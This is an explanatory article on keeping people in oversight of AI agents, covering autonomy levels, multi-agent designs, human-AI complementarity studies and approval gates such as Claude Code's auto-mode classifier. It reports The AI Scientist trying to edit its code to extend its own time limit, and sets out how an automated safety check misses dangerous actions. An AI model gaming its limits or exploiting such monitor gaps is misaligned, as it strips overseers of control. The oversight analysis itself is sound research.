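# Human-AI teaming versus full automation: keeping people in oversight of single agents and teams of agents

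## Agents, teams of agents and degrees of human involvement

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or searching a database, and uses the result to choose the next one. People and AI systems that share the work or the decisions on a task form a human-AI team. Under full automation, the system receives an instruction and carries out the task without any further human decision. Anyone who deploys an agent has to choose which decisions, if any, a person will still make, and this is harder when several agents work on the task together.

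Human oversight is a more pressing question for agents than for chatbots, because an agent takes actions itself, while a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. When OpenAI added an "agent mode" to ChatGPT in 2025, the company advertised it for "complex tasks from start to finish". In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of how people supervise agents, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that users of such a product hand over both the task and discretion, the judgment about which procedure to follow.

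The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, found that some writers apply it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over the order of steps. Reserving the word for systems that run in a loop has a clear advantage, because each action in a loop depends on the result of the one before, and most of the difficulties of oversight start with that dependence.

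### The agent loop

Suppose an agent in the accounts department of a small firm is told to pay the invoice for twelve office chairs if everything is in order. The agent opens the invoice, finds the purchase order, compares quantity and price, looks for a delivery record, checks the supplier's bank details against those on file, and enters the payment. Nobody programmed that sequence, and if there had been no delivery record, the agent might have searched the warehouse's emails instead.

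Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop in symbols. Let h_t be the history at step t, meaning the instruction plus every action and result so far. A decision rule π, in practice a language model, picks an action a_t from that history. The environment E returns an observation o_t, and the software adds both to the history:

a_t = π(h_t)

o_t = E(a_t)

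h_(t+1) = h_t + (a_t, o_t)

At the start, h_0 holds only the instruction. If a_0 is "open the invoice", then o_0 is the text of the invoice, and the model sees that text when it chooses a_1. On long tasks, the history can exceed the amount of text that the model can take in at once. The software then cuts some of the history, so an agent that is hours into a job may choose its next action without part of it.

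A language model can only produce text, as Weber points out. To make a payment, it writes a call that names a tool and specifies the amount and the account, and the surrounding software, which has the bank login, executes the call. Because the model chooses the action and the software carries it out, a designer can put an approval gate between the two steps, where the software holds the action until a person or an automated check permits it.

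### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the usual vocabulary for a person's role in such a system comes from the debate about weapons, though it also describes arrangements in other work, such as accounting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (human in the loop), those that fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them (human on the loop), and those that need no human (human out of the loop, or full automation).

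Under full automation, the agent finds that the documents match and sends the money. The clerk learns of the payment from the bank statement, if at all. With a human on the loop, the agent queues the payment for two o'clock, and the clerk can view the queue and cancel the payment before then. With a human in the loop, the agent prepares the payment and waits for the clerk to release it.

Having a person in the loop and having one on the loop can look alike on a diagram, but they differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the clerk is at lunch, the money still leaves at two o'clock when the clerk's role is on the loop, but stays where it is when the role is in the loop.

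Suppose the invoice carries a new bank account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or somebody may be impersonating the supplier. A fully automated system catches the fraud only if the agent treats the mismatch as a reason to stop. The clerk on the loop has until two o'clock to notice it. The clerk in the loop must decide before any money moves, but a clerk who approves hundreds of harmless payments may stop reading them.

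Of these positions, being on the loop is the easiest to hold in name only. Human Rights Watch (2013) also used "fully autonomous" for weapons that technically have a human on the loop but receive so little supervision that the human is effectively out of it. The clerk is also effectively out of the loop when a bank transfer settles in two seconds, however good the screen. Slower systems have the problem too. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022), a research review written with military operations in mind, expects that people who watch highly automated systems will normally have their attention elsewhere and will have to return it to the system at short notice when something unusual happens.

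A person can also step in at any of the four points Passi and Singh identify: before the user delegates the task, at the plan, during execution, and at the output. The clerk might cap payments at £2,000 in advance, read the agent's plan, hold the transfer, or review the week's paid invoices on Friday. The Friday review may be worth doing, but it doesn't put a person in the loop for those payments, because the money has already been sent.

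### Automation by degrees

Long before language models, engineers had finer scales of human involvement than "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied people who remotely steered underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation.

However, a single number for the whole job doesn't show which parts are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. One firm might have the agent collect and compare the documents, the clerk decide, and the agent make the transfer. Another might have the clerk read and type in the paper invoices, and automate everything after that. Both firms could describe themselves as half automated, although the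 clerk can refuse a payment only in the first and sees the original paper only in the second.

Critics object that such scales fix the division of labour permanently and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that the level can vary over time and between functions, and the National Academies committee sided with them. Researchers call automation adaptive when the system changes the level and adaptable when the person does. Adaptable automation keeps the clerk better prepared for the change, but the clerk may be too busy to make the switch when it would help.

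Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) applied the idea to AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They named their five levels after the user's role and compared them using one imagined request, in which a user wants help finding out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, its tools and its computer are the same at every level.

| Level and role of the user | Who plans | What the user does in the example |
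|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Runs the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan, keeps the data analysis, hands over the reading, and can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent | Comments on the plan and the findings and asks for changes, but cannot take over the work |
| 4. Approver | The agent | Supplies logins and confirms the format of the report; sees the plan, but the agent seeks no comment on it |
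| 5. Observer | The agent | Can read the activity log; the only control is an emergency off-switch |

The agent's abilities are the same in every row, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still be required to consult its user before every action. An agent that has only a calculator can run unsupervised in the background all day, so it is highly autonomous even though it can do very little. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and ties higher ones to stricter governance.

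In the older vocabulary, a level-5 system has a human on the loop if somebody reads its log and is ready to switch it off, though that is the person's only control and a crude one. If nobody reads the log, the same system is fully automated. Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so within a team of agents the "approver" of one agent may be another agent. A level-4 agent can then run for a week without any person approving anything.

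Commercial products have moved up this scale. Weber compared 22 systems and found that software sold as a "copilot" typically takes one step at a time and lets the user confirm or undo it, whereas software sold as an "agent" plans and executes many steps and then shows the user the outcome. Weber worked alone and relied largely on vendors' own descriptions, so the comparison is better evidence of a move toward automation than of how common each design is. The distinction is also slightly too simple, because OpenAI describes ChatGPT's agent mode as asking permission before consequential actions, which puts it nearer to level 4 than to level 5, and many builders let users set such permissions themselves.

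The National Academies committee adopted a definition of a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. By this definition, a clerk who approves payments is on a team with the agent. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to such language in 2021, arguing that "teammate" raises expectations that designers cannot meet. He preferred words such as "supertools" that make it clear the human is in control. The committee kept the word "team" but denied that it makes the members equal in authority. That seems reasonable, since both sides want a person in charge.

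### One agent or several

In a single-agent system, one model instance does all the planning and acting in one continuous record. It remains a single-agent system if the agent rereads and corrects its own work. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents work on a task and pass messages or results to each other or to a coordinator. Letting an agent call another agent, as it would call a search engine, is enough to make the system multi-agent.

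Kim and colleagues distinguish four arrangements by who has contact with whom. With three working agents A, B and C, and an orchestrator O (an agent that divides the task and combines the results), they look like this:

```
Independent:     A → merge    B → merge    C → merge
Centralized:     O ↔ A        O ↔ B        O ↔ C
Decentralized:   A ↔ B        B ↔ C        A ↔ C
Hybrid:          O ↔ A        O ↔ B        O ↔ C        A ↔ B
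```

Suppose the firm has ninety invoices to prepare, thirty for each agent, and one supplier has sent the same invoice twice, so that one copy goes to A and the other to B. In the independent arrangement, the agents have no contact and the merging step combines their results without comparing them, so the firm pays twice. In the centralized arrangement, both copies pass through the orchestrator, which can notice the match and send one back. In the decentralized arrangement, all the agents exchange findings in rounds until they agree, so A or B may spot the duplicate. The hybrid arrangement keeps the orchestrator and also lets some of the agents, here A and B, compare findings directly.

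All of this contact adds calls to the model. If one agent takes k turns, with one call per turn, then n independent agents make about nk calls, plus one for the merge. A centralized team that works in r rounds makes about rnk calls, plus r for the orchestrator. A decentralized team with d rounds of discussion makes about dnk calls, plus one. For three agents, ten turns each and two rounds, that is roughly 10 calls for the single agent, 31 for the independent team, 62 for the centralized one and 61 for the decentralized one. The hybrid team makes as many calls as the centralized one, plus those for its side conversations.

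Teams of agents also have a less visible drawback. A single agent can draw on its whole history, up to its context limit, but the members of a team have to condense what they know into messages, and details get lost. Whether the extra communication is worthwhile depends on the task.

Weber found that designs with a central agent were the most common among published case studies from one development platform in 2025. Anthropic's Research feature uses this kind of design. A lead agent plans a strategy, gives parts of the question to subagents that search in parallel, combines their findings, and decides whether to send out more subagents.

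### Two meanings of "intricate"

"Intricate" can mean two different things in the common claim that simple tasks can go to machines and intricate ones need a human, and each meaning calls for a different remedy.

A task may be intricate because its steps depend closely on each other, which affects how many agents to use. If step five needs everything learned in step four, giving the two steps to different agents means putting all of it into a message. A decomposable task, which splits into parts that can proceed separately, doesn't have this problem. But dependence is a matter of degree, and Kim and colleagues treat some dependence of later actions on earlier observations as a feature of every task that needs an agent.

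A task may also be intricate because nobody has fully stated the goal. Often a person knows the missing part but has not said it, so a human is needed to supply it, and adding agents will not help. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does a "goal-plan-execution gap", and their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows that such gaps are ordinary. For example, a scientific paper may report that the researchers "removed outliers", which involves deciding which measurements count as errors and how much variation the result can tolerate. An agent told to remove outliers has to make those decisions or find somebody who will.

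An AI system can be given an explicit limit and still misinterpret its purpose, as seems to have happened with The AI Scientist, which the software company Sakana AI built to automate research. The developers set a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have.

The two meanings are independent of each other, so there are four combinations, and everyday life has examples of each.

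| | Goal fully stated | Goal partly open |
|---|---|---|
| Steps separable | Checking ninety suppliers' tax numbers against a public register | Choosing the best family photographs from each month of the year |
| Steps dependent | Booking the cheapest train journey with three changes that arrives before nine | Renovating a kitchen |

Ninety agents could handle the tax numbers, and a person would only need to look at the failures. The train journey suits one agent because each connection depends on the arrival before it, but the task is still well delineated, since its goal, limits and test of success are known in advance. Twelve agents could sort the photographs, one for each month, but only the family can tell them whether "best" means the sharpest pictures or the ones with grandmother in them. The kitchen is intricate in both senses. Its parts depend on each other, so moving the sink means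 moving the pipes, and its goal is not settled in advance, because the household finds out what it wants partly by seeing what things cost.

A task's goal can become unclear while the task is underway. The payment for the chairs has dependent steps and a clear goal, because the firm's rule is to pay for goods received. If twelve chairs arrive and two are broken, the steps stay the same, but the rule no longer settles whether the firm has received twelve chairs or ten. The agent could choose either number and still give the clerk a payment that looks in order. If the approval screen shows only the supplier and the sum, the clerk will have no sign that there was anything to decide.

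## When a human improves on AI working alone

Suppose the approval screen does mention the two broken chairs, and the clerk reads it. The clerk will sometimes correct a payment that the agent got wrong and sometimes overrule one that it got right. The clerk's review makes the firm's payments more accurate only if the corrections outnumber the mistaken overrulings, which isn't guaranteed.

### Opportunity and risk

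*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured the opportunity for a human to improve on an AI's answers and the risk of making them worse. The opportunity is the share of cases in which the human is right and the AI is wrong, and the risk is the share in which the reverse is true. In all other cases both are right or both are wrong, so it makes no difference whose answer is used.

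Their study, from October 2026, uses 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some ask whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether an AI model is being deceptive, and others test facts, reasoning or knowledge of different cultures. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people, whom they recruited online, and took the most common answer among three people as the human answer. Out of every 1,000 questions, these committees, working without AI help, and Anthropic's model Sonnet did as follows:

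| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 498 | 127 |
| **Human wrong** | 155 | 220 |

The opportunity is therefore 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Call them O and R, and let B be the share of cases that both get right, which is 49.8%. Now imagine a perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either source has one:

AI alone = B + R = 65.3%

Human alone = B + O = 62.5%

Perfect selector = B + O + R = 78.0%

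The perfect selector beats the AI by O, the share of cases that only the human got right, and beats the human by R, the share that only the AI got right. The more accurate of the two is more often the only one to be right, so the selector's gain over it is the smaller of O and R, here 12.7 points. If an expert gets every case right that the AI does, R is zero, and even a perfect selector does no better than the expert alone.

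Real selectors don't know who is right. Suppose one starts from the AI's answers and hands some cases to the human. Let c be the share of the opportunity cases that it hands over, and f the share of the risk cases. Then:

gain over the AI = c × O − f × R

A selector that tosses a coin has c = f = 0.5 and loses 1.4 points. One that hands over 60% of the opportunity cases and 20% of the risk cases gains about 4.5 points, but the gain disappears if it hands over half of the risk cases instead of 20%. To gain anything on these questions, a selector has to be more than 1.22 times (R/O) as likely to hand over a case that only the human got right as one that only the AI got right.

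The opportunity depends on which cases each source gets wrong, as well as on how accurate each is. Two equally accurate sources can't correct each other if they fail on the same cases. Had Sonnet's errors been unrelated to the committees' errors, the opportunity would have been 0.625 × 0.347, or about 21.7%. It was 9 points lower because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Pairing either Sonnet or Google's Gemini with a human offered more room for improvement than pairing the two models, because the models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, against 0.41 for the pairs of human and model. Researchers use the term complementarity when humans and AI make different mistakes, so that a good combination could beat either alone.

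These figures probably overstate how much a human could improve on AI in an average task, because Shi and colleagues looked for tasks that are hard for AI. They dropped datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, including a test of finding hidden backdoors in programs, where the model scored 95.8% and a human could have corrected at most 4.2% of its answers.

### Why the opportunity is hard to use

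Shi and colleagues tried several rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's. One picks whichever source is more confident. Another picks the human when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, and a third uses both confidence scores to predict how likely each source is to be right. They tested the rules in 260 configurations, varying the dataset, the measure of confidence, how it was rescaled, and which people were paired with which model. For each configuration, they selected the rule that had done best on the test questions. Selecting rules after seeing the results makes them look better than they are, but the selected rules still averaged 0.3 points below the better source.

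AI models are often confident when they are wrong. Sonnet stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 73% of the time, and Gemini did so 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Rescaling the scores so that "80% confident" came closer to meaning right 80% of the time didn't reliably help, because a rule based on confidence has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and scores can match accuracy on average without doing that.

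*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same obstacle in May, in a study with 1,886 questions, over 420 participants and the model GPT-5-mini. The model alone scored 68.9%, and the best combination of human and AI answers scored 69.3%. The opportunity, where only the human was right, was just 8.9% of questions. Since the AI was 19 points more accurate than the people, the risk, where only the AI was right, must have been about 28%. To improve on the AI alone, a selector would have had to choose the human answer more than three times as often in an opportunity case as in a risk case. The rules for combining answers kept the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of questions. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from no gain, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

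Another way to choose between a human and the AI is by the kind of question. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at spotting manipulation and everyday fraud, while the AI was better at catching sabotage inside routine technical work. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written instructions and had a language model decide, from the question alone, who should answer it. On average, this scored about one point lower than AI alone, a difference within the range of chance. The instructions helped on a test of detecting lies but did harm on cultural knowledge, so patterns in who is good at what evidently don't carry over well from one set of tasks to another.

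Another way to combine people and AI is to show people the AI's work before they answer. Shi and colleagues tested this by having Sonnet offer three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, from which the person chose. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet had got wrong, while it rose by 7.3 points on those that Sonnet had got right. People's answers had become more like Sonnet's, which made people less useful for correcting it, and the opportunity defined above fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%.

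Offering several candidates was meant to prevent this but failed, because people seldom recognised the right alternative. On the lie-detection questions where Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of those who chose a listed candidate chose the right one. A second kind of help, in which Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it gave with high confidence, produced a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

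Shi and colleagues cannot confirm that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so part of the fall in accuracy on the AI's errors could reflect who took part. In a smaller study by Xu and colleagues, people saw the model's two most likely answers on its least confident questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could easily be chance. Both studies support the view that such help mainly leads people to adopt the AI's correct answers. It is less certain that it also stops them from making corrections they would otherwise have made. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, or having them commit to an answer before they see any advice.

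### What hundreds of experiments add up to

These two studies used paid members of the public, who may be worse judges than a firm's own staff. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, provide much broader evidence with a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) covering 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI.

Experiments measure success in different units, such as diagnoses, sales or marks out of ten, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g:

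g = J × (average of the first group − average of the second group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread, and here it is pooled over both groups. J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If people alone average 50 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 20, a g of 0.5 in favour of people with AI means that people with AI average about 60.

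On average, people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better of the human alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). On the imaginary test, they would score 7 points lower than the better of the two. A company that compares its staff before and after they get an AI assistant will see the improvement, but may never discover that the human or the AI alone would have done better.

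The same researchers had found nearly the same thing two years earlier. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Humans working with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The later analysis uses almost entirely different experiments, so the agreement is good evidence that the pattern wasn't specific to older AI.

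In the 2024 analysis, the human-AI combination beat both the human and the AI alone where the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments found both outcomes with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. In sorting images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, and so chose when to rely on the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it. If they are right, people would be least able to correct an AI on the tasks where it has overtaken them.

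Dividing the labour looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, whether compared with humans alone or with the better of the human and the AI working alone. In the accounts department, the agent might match the ninety invoices to their orders while the clerk rings suppliers whose bank details have changed, instead of checking all ninety matches again. However, experiments with divided labour may differ from the others in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test. In 2024 they had only four such comparisons, which showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

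The averages have further limits. The result of −0.35 in the 2026 analysis comes entirely from the 171 of its 1,955 comparisons that include the AI working alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the AI systems in it are probably weaker than those now on sale.

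There are exceptions to the average. In Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, 69 participants in a classroom experiment played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop over many rounds. When they saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning before placing the order themselves, they earned about 10% more than the model alone or people with only a standard stock-control formula, whichever earned more. One reason was that people responded better when orders never arrived. The formula kept counting those orders as stock in transit, and the model often used that count, but people noticed the empty shelves and ordered more.

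An average gain like this might only mean that weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, without anyone scoring higher than both the AI and their own unaided play. Baek and colleagues could not check this directly, because nobody played the same scenario both with and without the model. Instead, they proved a lower bound on the share of people who gained from the combination. Each person's benchmark is the better of their own score without the model and the model's score. If 70% of benchmarks fall at or below some mark, but only 10% of the scores people achieve with the model's help do, then at least 60% of people must have beaten their benchmark. The lower bounds for the three scenarios are 30%, 36% and 60%.

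In the game, unlike in a set of isolated questions, earlier decisions continue to affect later rounds. People can see when a delivery is missing, which gives them a specific reason to distrust the next recommendation. How people were involved also mattered. In another version, the model placed the orders and people could only give it general guidance every four rounds. This version scored 0.464 on the study's scale, compared with 0.482 for the model alone and 0.534 when people placed each order. The result comes from only three scenarios, but it gives reason to doubt that occasional guidance brings the same benefits as making the decisions.

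### How far full automation reaches

People have less to correct as AI improves, so it matters how much work agents can already do alone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures this most directly. It uses 240 projects in fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis, nearly all of them paid jobs that freelancers had completed. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether the result meets the brief at least as well as the professional's version and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

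In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, about twice the figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%) and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (21.3%). At this pace, a firm's decision about where it needs people can go out of date within months.

These tasks are well defined, though. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client and made sure each brief contained everything needed. Work with an open goal, such as the kitchen renovation, would have been hard to include. Even at a score of 41.3%, a client who accepted everything unseen would receive unacceptable work about 59 times in 100, so someone has to identify the failures. They judged that automated graders couldn't do this well enough in 2025 and relied on trained people, who opened the files and compared them. A human has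 plenty to add here, but the job has moved from doing the work to checking it.

In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (June 2025) announced that a Microsoft system, MAI-DxO, could diagnose up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The comparison wasn't entirely fair because, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the cases were extreme and the physicians were generalists who had no access to search engines or colleagues.

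Even so, with a gap that size, a selector would rarely gain by choosing the doctor's answer over the AI's. The physicians averaged 20%, according to Margondai and colleagues. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the opportunity (cases where only the doctor is right) cannot exceed 15%. If the two made errors independently, the opportunity would be 3% and the risk (cases where only the AI is right) would be 68%. To match the AI's accuracy, a doctor with the final say would then have to be about 23 times as likely to overrule the AI in the first kind of case as in the second. Physicians with their usual references and colleagues would presumably do better than 20%, and specialists might do better still. But unless they closed most of the gap, always giving the doctor the final say would probably make diagnoses of such cases less accurate.

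### What average accuracy leaves out

All of this counts every error as equal. A mistaken hold on a £40 stationery bill and a payment to a fraudster each lower accuracy by one case, but no firm would regard them as equally bad. It makes more sense to hand a case to a person when:

chance that only the human is right × cost of the AI's error > chance that only the AI is right × cost of the human's error + cost of the human's time

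Suppose the agent pays 1,000 invoices and its only mistake is paying a fraudulent one for £8,000. The clerk would stop the fraud, but would also wrongly hold 30 valid payments, at £20 each in late fees, and take about 17 hours at £20 an hour. Accuracy would fall from 99.9% to 97.0%, but the firm would be £7,060 better off. This is the best argument for human oversight of systems that outperform people on average, and none of the studies above refutes it.

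Human review only helps if the reviewer catches the errors. When Shi and colleagues asked people to judge unsafe agent plans, they recognised 89.7% of them unaided, but only 81.2% when shown Sonnet's candidate answers. Those people knew they were looking for unsafe plans, and it is harder to spot one dangerous command among hundreds of harmless approval requests. The risk of serious harm is a reason to have a good check, but that check doesn't have to be a person.

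Supervisors also need practice to catch errors. Margondai and colleagues discuss an observational study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies. After AI assistance became routine, the rate at which they found precancerous growths without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics reply that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so the study doesn't establish that the doctors had lost skill. If people do get worse at tasks they no longer perform, supervisors will become less able to catch errors during the years when everyone is relying on them to do so.

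Some decisions have no right answer apart from what somebody wants, so it is unclear what it would mean for the AI to be more accurate. Xu and colleagues argue that judgements about values need human grounding for this reason, especially in unfamiliar situations. That seems correct, but it doesn't follow that any human can provide it. For one dataset in the study by Shi and colleagues, the task was to identify which of two AI replies the original participant in a conversation had preferred. Committees of strangers were right 46.1% of the time, only a little more often than a small AI model at 41.0%. The strangers saw less of the conversation than the participants had, which may partly explain their low score. Even so, a family that wants its photograph album to reflect its own taste gains little from having somebody else approve the choices.

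When a payment goes wrong or a patient dies, people want somebody who can explain the decision and answer for it, and a language model cannot be fined or struck off. In some settings, the law or professional ethics rules out full automation. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it then makes sense to compare the team with the human alone, because AI alone isn't an option. But making someone responsible for a decision doesn't give them control over it. If a clerk has three seconds per payment and no access to the documents, naming the clerk as the responsible person protects only the firm. Responsibility can instead lie with whoever decided to deploy the system and set its limits, which seems more honest for fast, routine decisions.

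Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and reject the most autonomous systems altogether. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give an agent more control, and they are most concerned about safety. The argument has force against agents that can act widely and irreversibly, because nobody can list in advance everything such an agent might do. It is less convincing as a general rule, because the risk could rise with autonomy and still be small, or the benefits could rise faster. If an AI diagnoses far more patients correctly than their doctors do, letting the doctors overrule it also harms some patients. A defender of Mitchell and colleagues could fairly reply that a system which only names a disease is far from fully autonomous, since somebody else still decides on the treatment.

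In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about who should make decisions, people or AI. The dispute began with *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), that report described a disagreement about letting superintelligent AI one day make some decisions in people's place, and said some people inside Anthropic were sympathetic to the idea. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control".

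Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The dispute had conflated letting AI govern with giving it more freedom in particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei opposes the first but thinks the second clearly desirable in many cases. He also said that it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI on its own. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with him, and that Amodei accused rival chief executives of dealing in slogans. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address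 his own earlier remarks on the subject. These men all run competing businesses that sell AI, so their statements are better evidence of what they disagree about than of who is right.

Accuracy is a good reason to automate performing a task, but not to automate governing. A voter doesn't lose the right to vote because a model could better predict which party would raise incomes. But many ordinary tasks include a little governing. An agent that sorts applications for council housing has to rank a family in a damp flat against a pensioner who cannot manage the stairs, and if the council hasn't decided who comes first, the agent will. The council could write the ranking rule itself and let the agent apply it to 10,000 applications. It would then have made the decision that belongs to it, without a person approving each case.

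## Asking a human to approve each action

The council doesn't need to approve each case because it has written its rule down. When nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, the usual safeguard is an approval gate, which holds actions until a person approves them. Most of the evidence on these gates comes from coding agents, which write software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. One wrong command can delete a company's data, so developers made these agents ask the user before acting.

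### One command at the gate

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate version of a project where someone can work without affecting the rest. The agent looks up the branches on a shared server and proposes a command to delete all those whose names fit a pattern. The example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains how auto mode, an automated check, handles such a command.

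The software first applies fixed rules, which allow tools that can only read or search, commands that the user has put on a permitted list, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Deleting branches on a server is none of these, so a second language model checks the command. This model first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks the command, it reviews it again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer replaces the first.

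The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent's arguments therefore can't influence whether the check approves a deletion, and neither can instructions an attacker plants in a web page. But when the agent tries to cancel job 4127, the check can't determine whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

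Here the check should block the command, since the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The software sends the agent the refusal and the reason for it, and the agent looks for a safer option, such as deleting only the local branches. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

Anthropic tested the second look on 10,000 actions from its own staff's ordinary work. The quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look cut this to 0.4%. But the second look also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second look could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the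 danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

The text of a command can be a poor guide to its effects, whoever approves it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving "python3 setup.py" looks routine but permits whatever code is in that script. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes software that checks the effects instead. It runs each command once in an isolated working environment, records what the command does, and restores the earlier state if the command fails the check. This can bring back deleted files but can't unsend an email, so some commands still need a decision before they run.

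### Which actions deserve a gate

Anthropic's default rules block four kinds of action: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (for example, by switching off logs), relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a confirmation step when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. It says a log and a later check are enough for low-risk steps such as moving between web pages.

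In the accounts department, the agent could read invoices and draft payments without human approval, because the clerk can delete a draft. Changing a supplier's bank details should require approval, even though no money moves immediately, because every later payment will go to the new account.

A firm can also reduce the number of approvals needed by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated workspace that limits what the agent can reach and contains most of its mistakes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting commands run freely in a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. The figure measures only the reduction in interruptions, and safety still depends on the sandbox's settings.

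It may seem safer still to put a gate in front of everything. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how this can backfire. Let ℓ be the number of requests a reviewer has already handled, and C the number they can handle before tiring. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is assumed to be:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, 70% of them after 40 requests, and 20% after 65. Turan simulated this reviewer on 125 agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when the gate sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review.

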